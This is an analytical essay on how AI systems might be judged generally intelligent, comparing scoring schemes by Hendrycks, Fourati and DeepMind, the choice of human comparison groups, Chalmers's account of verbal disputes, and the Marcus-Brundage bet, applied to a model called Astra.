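To judge from GPT-5's scores whether it is generally intelligent, someone has to decide whether its ten out of ten for mathematics can make up for its zero for storing long-term memories. The decathlon uses compensatory scoring, so a superb long jump can make up for a slow 1,500 metres. A pilot's medical examination is non-compensatory, because perfect hearing doesn't make up for failing eyesight. Researchers have proposed ways of judging AI systems based on each principle, and the same system can do well on one and fail another.

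### Adding up ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems much like decathletes. They give each of their ten abilities up to ten points and add them up:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
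| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026 the project's web page still listed only these two models. A newer model tested under the same conditions would again score zero on memory storage, so its total couldn't exceed 90%.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the abilities equally is a choice, but it makes little difference here. Doubling the weight of any one ability would give GPT-5 a score between 52% and 61%.

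Nobody has given the whole test to a sample of people, so a score of 57% doesn't show that a system has slightly more than half of a person's abilities. The pass mark is 100%, which Hendrycks and colleagues say means mastery of everything tested, not merely a college degree. Algebra and calculus are worth two points each, so the historian who can't do algebra would fail. So would many other well-educated adults, since the sample questions include the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. A total below 100% therefore can't show that a system lacks general intelligence, unless most people lack it too.

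With a pass mark of 100%, strengths in some abilities can't make up for weaknesses in others, because each ability earns at most ten points and a system needs full marks in all ten. Strengths make up for weaknesses only in totals below 100%, which people use to judge how close a system is to AGI.

### Fourati's stricter averages

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects to those lower totals, arguing that a system that fails completely at long-term memory or perception isn't general, whatever its average. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, and warn that a system that scores 90% overall but can't store memories would be severely limited. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

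Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages called generalized means. For n scores, s₁ to sₙ, the formula is

Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p).

The exponent p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average. When p is 0, the formula would divide by zero, so Fourati uses the value it approaches as p nears 0. That value is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of all n scores. When p is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/s for each score s. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

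Suppose a system scores 0.9 on one ability and 0.1 on another. The arithmetic mean of the two scores is 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.3 and the harmonic mean is 0.18.

A single zero would reduce the geometric and harmonic means to zero, so Fourati raises any score below one millionth to one millionth. He then averages Mₚ over all exponents from −1 to 1:

integrated score = ½ ∫₋₁¹ Mₚ dp.

He reports these results:

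| Average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Integrated | 7% | 24% |

His arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is one point higher than the published total, which doesn't affect the argument. He considers the harshest averages "excessively punitive" because they hide real progress, and prefers the integrated score as a compromise.

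Multiplying scores makes sense when a task needs several abilities at once. Someone who forgets the beginning of a film won't understand the end, even if her eyesight is excellent. But many tasks don't need all ten abilities. Solving an equation on paper, for example, doesn't require hearing. So no single exponent can be right for both tasks.

Fourati also appeals to psychology, pointing out that human abilities tend to rise and fall together and that extreme imbalance goes with impairment. That is often true, but it doesn't show that imbalance rules out general intelligence. Standard IQ tests add up scores from different subtests, which is how H.M. could have an above-average IQ despite his amnesia.

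### A person with no lasting memory

We can test Fourati's measure on a person who has full marks in nine abilities and zero in memory storage. Scores run from 0 to 1, and his floor replaces her zero with one millionth. Her arithmetic mean is then about 0.9. Her geometric mean is the tenth root of one millionth, or about 0.25, and her harmonic mean is 10 / (9 + 1,000,000), or about 0.00001.

The table also shows the results with a floor of 0.01 and, for comparison, those of a system with half marks in everything:

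| Average | Person, floor of 0.000001 | Person, floor of 0.01 | Half marks in everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Geometric | 25% | 63% | 50% |
| Harmonic | 0.001% | 9% | 50% |
| Integrated | 38% | 56% | 50% |

With Fourati's floor, the integrated score ranks the mediocre system above a person who is perfect at nine things out of ten. The higher floor reverses that ranking, even though the person's abilities and the test are the same.

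Fourati describes the floor as the smallest competence a test can detect. By that reasoning, one millionth is far too low. A memory test with 100 questions can't detect a score below 0.01, which is one correct answer. With a floor of 0.01, GPT-5's geometric mean rises from 16% to 39% and its integrated score from 24% to 36%.

The choice of units also changes the result. Fourati's main formula uses scores out of 100 and his appendix uses scores from 0 to 1, but both set the floor at one millionth. His geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 matches the 0-to-1 scale. With scores out of 100, it would be about 10%.

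The strict averages also depend on how we divide the abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing and retrieving long-term memories as two abilities, on which GPT-5 scores 0% and 40%. If we combined them into one ability with a score of 20%, the zero would disappear. GPT-5's geometric mean would rise from about 15%, using the published scores, to 54%, but its arithmetic mean only from 57% to 61%.

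Dividing abilities more finely has the opposite effect. GPT-5's 70% reasoning score includes a zero for adaptation, a small part of the test that requires working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean within reasoning would reduce the 70% to 19% if the parts keep their weights, and to 5% if they count equally.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a still stricter rule, which sets a threshold for each family of abilities and counts only the system's worst result within that family. Under this rule, GPT-5 would get zero in seven of the ten abilities, based on the detailed scores of Hendrycks and colleagues. Most healthy people would also do badly, since they usually get at least one low score when they take many tests.

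Fourati offers some outside support for his measure. GPT-5's 24% is much closer than 58% to its scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 18% for the Pro version and 10% for another. But ARC-AGI-2 scores are the share of puzzles a system solves, while Fourati's measure is an average across ten abilities, so the similarity may be a coincidence. The match also didn't hold for GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-2 but, with a zero for memory storage, couldn't get more than 38% on Fourati's integrated score.

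His objection still has some force, because an average can hide a serious gap. The strict averages avoid this problem, but their results depend heavily on how we treat scores near zero, where tests are least informative.

### Ten faculties without a total

Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), does not give a total score. It lists ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. It proposes giving people and AI systems the same tasks under the same conditions, then reporting what percentage of the people each system outperforms on each faculty.

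The people would be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This corrects the lack of robust comparisons with people that Burnell and colleagues see in earlier proposals, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues.

The framework also differs in what it tests. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, and would give the human participants the same tools. They acknowledge that this can distort some tests, because looking up a historical date doesn't show that the system remembers it. They would measure speed separately from the ten faculties.

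They set no pass mark for AGI, but describe three possible profiles:

- A system below the human median on at least one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations.
- A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many.
- A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

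They come closest to a verdict when they write that a system lagging behind people on one or more faculties "cannot match the generality of human intelligence".

In March, no one could have completed such a profile for any system, because many of the tests didn't exist. In DeepMind's announcement of the framework, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) identified five abilities with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these abilities. Much of the dispute over memory and planning concerns two of them, learning and executive functions.

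### How many people would pass

Surprisingly few people are above the median on all ten faculties. Suppose that every pair of the ten abilities correlates at 0.5. As before, we can treat each score as the sum of a shared part and a specific part, both with an average of zero and the same variance.

A person is above the median on an ability if its specific part is greater than the negative of the shared part. For ten abilities, we compare ten specific parts with this one number. All eleven numbers are independent draws from the same bell curve, so each is equally likely to be the lowest. The person is above the median on all ten only if the negative of the shared part is the lowest, which has a 1 in 11 chance.

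By the same reasoning, any number of above-median abilities from zero to ten is equally likely. We can therefore work out how many people would pass other rules:

| Requirement | Share of people who meet it |
|---|---|
| Average of the ten scores above the median | 1 in 2 |
| Above the median on at least six | 5 in 11 |
| Above the median on at least eight | 3 in 11 |
| Above the median on all ten | 1 in 11 |
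| At the 99th percentile or higher on all ten | about 1 in 100,000 |

If the abilities didn't correlate at all, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten.

The calculation is a problem for DeepMind's negative verdict. If lagging behind people means scoring below the median, ten out of eleven people can't match the generality of human intelligence. Burnell and colleagues may mean a much larger lag, but then they need to say how large.

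It also changes how we should read their second profile. They write that a system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the half is made up of different people each time. A system exactly at the median on all ten would beat only one person in eleven on every faculty, since the rest would each be better than it at something.

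Requiring above-median scores on every ability is therefore too strict a test of whether a system is generally intelligent in the way that ordinary people are, though it could still be sensible for a system that has to stand in for many different people. A rule based on human unevenness would set a lower limit, perhaps near a typical person's lowest score across the ten abilities. If scores on the abilities have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, that limit is about 84 on an IQ-style scale. GPT-5 would fail even this rule because it can't store anything between sessions.

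### Which people to compare with

Changing the comparison group can reverse the verdict even when the rule stays the same. If the median adult scores 100 on each of the ten abilities, a system that scores 105 on all of them would be above the median on every one and pass. Compared with a well-educated group whose median is 110, the same system would fail on all ten.

The effect is larger for specialised skills. If one adult in ten plays chess seriously, a system that plays as well as the median serious player is better than about 95% of all adults. So it is average or outstanding depending on whether the comparison includes adults who don't play seriously.

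Published definitions cover most of this range. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists one, common in surveys of experts, that requires a system to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". If "a typical human" means an ordinary member of the public, the standard for surgery is very low, because most people have never operated on anyone. If it means a typical member of each profession, no person has ever met the definition. A stricter definition in the same work requires a system to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

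These definitions produce different verdicts on Astra even if everyone agrees on what it can do. Astra is far ahead of the median adult in mathematics but well behind people at judging physical scenes. Compared with ordinary adults, it might pass a rule that averages ability across tasks, but it would fail one that requires it to match them on every task. It would fail under either rule if the comparison were with the best people in every field.

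Majumdar (2026) goes further in *The Relativity of AGI*, arguing that "human-level" has no definite meaning because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has fixed which tasks to compare them on. He holds that a system can be general only relative to a set of tasks, a specified frequency for each task, a scoring method, and limits on resources such as time and computing power.

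He also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can reverse the verdict. For example, a system that always succeeds at nine kinds of task and always fails at a tenth just meets a pass mark of 90% if all ten kinds are equally common. If the tenth kind makes up 11% of the tasks, the system's success rate drops to 89% and it no longer passes.

This is a good reason to state the tasks and the comparison group in any claim about AGI, but it doesn't make all such claims arbitrary. Whether someone is tall also depends on the comparison group, but a person of two metres is tall compared with almost any group. Similarly, a system has a stronger claim to generality if it does well under many reasonable choices of tasks and comparison group than if its success depends on a single choice.

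### Grading breadth and performance separately

An earlier Google DeepMind proposal, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), avoids a single verdict by grading a system's performance separately from its breadth. It classes each system as narrow or general and assigns its performance to one of several levels. "Emerging" is below "Competent", which requires at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while "Superhuman" means better than everyone.

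*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the resulting grid. Deep Blue, which only plays chess, is a narrow Virtuoso. Leading language models of the time counted as Competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple computer programs. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), the models of about 2024 had reached only "Emerging AGI" as general systems. The same kind of model can therefore appear in two places on the grid, and the two placements describe an uneven profile better than an average of the two levels would.

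The framework also allows more gaps. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise it, a Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, so it could fail completely at a few. Physical abilities would make a system more general, but the framework doesn't require them. If "most" means at least six abilities out of ten, the calculation above suggests that a little under half of people would meet a similar standard, compared with one in eleven who are above the median on all ten. But a standard based on skilled adults is hard to meet, because few people have most skills, let alone at the level of the median person who has them.

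*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to grading breadth only as "narrow" or "general". They propose five levels, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. This seems an improvement, since a model that can write, program and translate but not see is broader than Deep Blue and narrower than a person.

Counting tasks doesn't measure how much each missing ability matters, however many grades there are. Face recognition and lasting memory could each account for one failure in ten, though far more of what people do depends on memory. The tests also overlap. Advanced mathematics needs reasoning, and following a film needs both sight and working memory, so one weakness can lower several scores or hardly affect any. To choose a sensible limit for each ability, researchers would need to find out which real tasks a system can no longer do when that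 ability is weak. Burnell and colleagues say most of this work remains to be done.

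## Whether the disagreement is about facts or about a word

People who agree about all of Astra's scores can still disagree about whether it is an AGI, because they combine the scores differently or compare them with different people's scores. So how much of the dispute is about AI systems, and how much is about the meaning of "general intelligence"?

### Barring the word

In 1907 the philosopher William James described an argument about a squirrel. A man walks around a tree, and the squirrel keeps moving around the trunk so that the tree is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means being north of it, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees about who moved where, so distinguishing the two meanings settles the argument.

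David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because people disagree about what an expression means. To test for this, the two sides stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, then check whether any part of the original disagreement remains. People arguing over whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can drop the word and still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife, so their dispute is about facts. People arguing over whether Pluto is a planet may agree about its size, its orbit and everything else except what to call it.

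When the question has the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests giving each meaning its own label. Here are four meanings of AGI that people have used:

| Label | Meaning | Does Astra qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI₁ | Can attempt an open-ended range of tasks posed in words | Almost certainly |
| AGI₂ | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work, with little supervision | Unclear without evidence from most kinds of work |
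| AGI₃ | Matches a well-educated adult in every broad mental ability | Not on its own, because the model retains nothing between sessions |
| AGI₄ | Learns a wide range of new skills efficiently | Disputed |

Much of the public argument disappears when people use these labels. When Huang said in March that AGI had been achieved, he conceded that AI agents couldn't build another Nvidia, and Marcus would hardly dispute that. Forrester classes Astra as an early, "competent" AGI, while the AGI Society considers the case unproven. But Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that Forrester's analysts accept that Astra's learning lasts only for a session, that it collaborates unreliably and that it needs close supervision. Sceptics cite the same limits as reasons to withhold the label.

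People can also agree in words while meaning different things. Brockman and Agüera y Arcas both say that AGI is here, but Agüera y Arcas told Musser that it came with language, which puts its arrival years before Astra. He means AGI₁, and Brockman evidently means something more demanding.

### What is left

If a dispute is merely verbal, the right response would seem to be to declare it over, as Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, observes. But *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that anyone who brings this charge against a philosophical debate has a heavy burden of proof, because philosophers usually state their positions with care. Huang's three-word post deserves less of that protection than the work of Chen's group or Chollet, and between careful opponents several disagreements survive without the word:

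- Can a system pick up an unfamiliar job without its developers retraining it?
- When a task departs from what training covered, does the system do slightly worse or fail completely?
- Can its users tell from its successes where it will fail?
- Will the present methods close the remaining gaps?

Even the question about the unfamiliar job contains words that could start another verbal dispute. Brockman counts a system as adapting to its user if it reads its own notes, while Dupoux and colleagues say that models in use learn essentially nothing. Chalmers advises repeating the test, so we should bar the word "learn" as well. We could then ask whether Astra, with its notes and other records intact, would make fewer mistakes in an accounts office in its sixth month than in its first week, and how its improvement would compare with a new employee's. People who disagree about AGI would probably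 make different predictions, and an experiment could show who was right.

No experiment of this kind would satisfy Feser, who holds that a computer responds only to the form of symbols and never grasps their meaning. He could accept every prediction about the accounts office and still deny that the system is intelligent. Chalmers allows for disputes like this. If a concept is basic enough, people who can't use its name may have no other way to state a real disagreement about it, so their failure to restate the disagreement doesn't prove that it was only about a word.

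Some of the remaining disagreement is about values. An employer who needs the accounts done this week may care only about performance, but one who expects the job to change every year will care more about learning. The two could agree about everything Astra can do and still have good reasons to want different things from it.

### Vague terms and clusters

"General intelligence" may also be a vague term like "tall", with no precise meaning to discover. A man of two metres is tall and a man of one and a half metres isn't, but no single millimetre between those heights obviously makes the difference. Some philosophers think a sharp boundary exists but nobody can know where it is. Chalmers points out that even if it does exist, two people who agree about a man's height and argue over whether he is tall are having a verbal dispute.

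If generality is vague in this way, one missing ability will rarely decide whether a system is general. A system with a great many abilities remains general without one of them, just as a man with a full head of hair doesn't become bald by losing one hair. But if we removed an adult's abilities one at a time until only arithmetic was left, what remained would be no more generally intelligent than a pocket calculator, even though each loss may seem too small to matter. So enough gaps can disqualify a system, even if there may be no particular gap at which generality ends.

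A term can also depend on a cluster of features, none of which is necessary. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was the word "game". Many games have winners, but a child bouncing a ball against a wall doesn't win anything. For some clusters, a rule sets how many features are enough. For many years, researchers classified a patient as having lupus if the patient met at least four of 11 criteria, which included a facial rash, arthritis and kidney disease, so two patients could qualify with no criteria in common.

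If general intelligence is a cluster of this kind, lacking a single ability, such as planning, physical reasoning or lasting memory, can't disqualify a system. This gives defenders of current AI only limited support, because abilities depend on one another. A system that can't retain what it has practised may also fail to gain expertise, manage long projects or correct its habits, and would then lack four features of the cluster because of one gap. A cluster term can also have a required feature, and nobody has shown that "general intelligence" doesn't require some capacity to learn, which even the people with severe amnesia had.

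### Moving the goalposts

Defenders of current AI often complain, with some justification, that critics change the definition whenever a machine meets it. Musser writes that after each advance, such as victories at chess and Go or the rise of chatbots, the field redrew the boundary between people and machines to keep them apart. He adds that the leading AI companies are now trying to remove the boundary, so people can loosen the definition as well as tighten it. Twenty years ago, few people would have called a closely supervised system AGI.

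Changing a criterion can be fair. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without any such wider ability, so people who then stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence had a better reason than a machine's victory.

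In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of about 960 lines that scored above the human average on some IQ tests. It could only answer the types of question it was written for, so its score was weaker evidence of wider ability than a person's would be. The same is true of a language model's exam results.

It is different if someone says that a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad would prove general intelligence, sees an AI system win one, and then asks for something harder without explaining why the medal wasn't enough. The timing of an objection can help distinguish the two cases. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of Turing's imitation game in which GPT-4.5, told to play a particular character, passed for the human 73% of the time. Few people concluded that it was generally intelligent. But the philosopher Ned Block had argued in 1981 that a machine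 could pass such a test by looking up stored replies, much as Maudlin argues now, so that objection wasn't invented to explain away the machine's success.

Forrester's analysts accuse Marcus of moving the goalposts. They say he helped develop a definition that requires the versatility of a well-educated adult, but answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage. The dates weaken this accusation, since Marcus and Brundage agreed on the tasks at the end of 2024 and the definition appeared in October 2025. Marcus also gained little by switching, since Astra would fail the definition's memory test, as GPT-5 did.

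### Ten tasks chosen in advance

The best protection against moving goalposts is to write down the criteria before anyone knows the result. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, asked whether AI would be able to do at least eight of these things by that date:

1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it accurately without spoilers.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
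3. Write engaging short biographies without obvious inventions.
4. Master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without citing cases that don't exist.
6. Turn a plain description into more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
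10. Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

The AI must complete the three prize-level tasks with little or no human help, and a panel of judges decides whether it has succeeded. If it succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it fails, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage needed to be about 91% confident of success for the bet to be worthwhile. An early forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, put Brundage's chance of winning at 17%.

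The rule treats general intelligence as a cluster of abilities, since a system can fail any two of the ten tasks and still win the bet. But three of the tasks are prize-level, so a winning system must succeed at one or more that almost no human can do. Forrester and one of Marcus and Brundage's readers considered the prize-level tasks too close to superintelligence. That objection is fair if the aim is to test for ordinary human generality. Most people couldn't write the legal briefs or the code either, so nearly everyone would fail the test. Success at eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but falling short of eight would be very weak evidence against it.

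The bet is also about what "AI systems" can do, which leaves open whether several programs could share the tasks. If eight specialised programs each succeeded at one task, we would learn little about whether any of them was general. Marcus was stricter in a forecast recorded in *2025 in AI predictions*, saying that no single system would manage more than four tasks by the end of 2025.

In a comment reposted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. By 6 September he thought Astra might meet one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. Marcus is a party to the bet, and these are his estimates rather than rulings by the judges. Astra's record in ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the video-game task, though those games wait for the player to move. OpenAI also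 used Astra to convert a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, into checkable form. This is relevant to the tenth task, but one proof doesn't establish that Astra could translate any proof it was given.

### Astra against the proposed tests

The AGI Society noted that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted, then compared Astra with the Marcus-Brundage tasks and many older proposals. The computer pioneer Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Another proposal would have a robot enrol at a university and earn a degree, and Nils Nilsson proposed testing whether machines could do the jobs people are paid for. Other tests cover creativity and learning new games.

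Nobody has run many of these tests on Astra. The society's evidence on the imitation game, for example, comes from earlier GPT models. According to Diario TI, the society separates direct results for Astra from results for its predecessors, estimates, and abilities it found no comparable test for, and concludes that the published evidence doesn't yet justify calling Astra an AGI. This conclusion is weaker than a finding that Astra lacks the abilities not yet shown.

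The society also distinguishes Astra's work from that of a more capable internal model, which produced the Navier–Stokes proof that Astra helped to check. One system's achievements can't support a claim that another is AGI.

Astra's best-known result, its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with one of the two harnesses, doesn't settle the matter either. ARC Prize told ACS, the Australian Computer Society's news service, that the model was meaningful progress but that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, this is because the games are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, while the real world is more open-ended. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told ACS that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is meant to be general.

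Chollet had expressed much the same caution in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 did well on the first version of ARC. He wrote that passing the test didn't amount to AGI, and that AGI would have arrived once it became impossible to devise tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The puzzles have changed since then but the standard hasn't, so he doesn't seem to have moved the goalposts. The standard is demanding, however, because a single odd weakness would keep a system from meeting it, and people would fail the equivalent test if machines set the tasks.

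### "Jagged AGI", or no AGI at all

Some people would rather qualify the label "AGI" than argue over it. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI", and his definition of AGI leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. Adding "jagged" makes it clear that serious gaps remain. But Mollick had already applied the term to o3 and Gemini 2.5 in a 2025 passage that Willison quotes. He now says that the gaps have shifted from mainly simple errors or invented facts to lapses of judgement that are harder to describe. Because the same label fits models from both dates, readers can learn little from it about which gaps a system has.

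Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, doubts that there will be an "AGI moment." In February 2026, Das reports, he told a summit in India that if abilities remain jagged, a system could be very weak in some ways while already being dangerous in others. He wants scientists to evaluate particular capabilities and risks instead. Astra is an example of this unevenness. Business Standard reports that it was the first model to cross OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems largely by itself, yet it completed well under half of a set of office workflows. Its weakness at the workflows doesn't make its hacking ability less dangerous, so an average of the two scores would be of little use to anyone assessing the risk.

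*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, proposes settling the definition of AGI before judging any claim about it. It scores candidate definitions on five criteria and asks who wrote each one, who profits from it, who certifies that a system has met it and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones tested this approach on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on performance, and failed under those based on levels of ability, human psychology or efficient learning. For economic definitions, there was too little evidence that AI could replace workers.

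He chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so his results show how the method works rather than what Astra is. He also doubts that better AI alone will end the argument. He points out that "intelligence" is partly a word of praise, like "art" or "democracy", and people may keep disagreeing about what deserves it even after they agree on the facts.

### What depends on the label

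For most users, very little depends on whether a system is called generally intelligent. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* remarks that an AI lawyer doesn't need to understand five-dimensional topology, and notes that Huang had recently called the term effectively meaningless. Investors didn't seem to care much about his announcement either, according to Roytburg. Regulators can often avoid the question too. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

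Chalmers gives contracts as an example of where verbal disputes matter, because someone has to decide whether the parties have kept their promises. An agreement between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as a system able to generate up to $100 billion in profit (Windows Central, *Sam Altman says that if GPT-8 were to solve quantum gravity*). A system with enormous gaps could meet that definition if customers paid for what it did well. In October 2025 the two companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Some of Microsoft's rights and payments depended on the outcome, so the panel's choice between AGI₁ and AGI₃ would have affected them.
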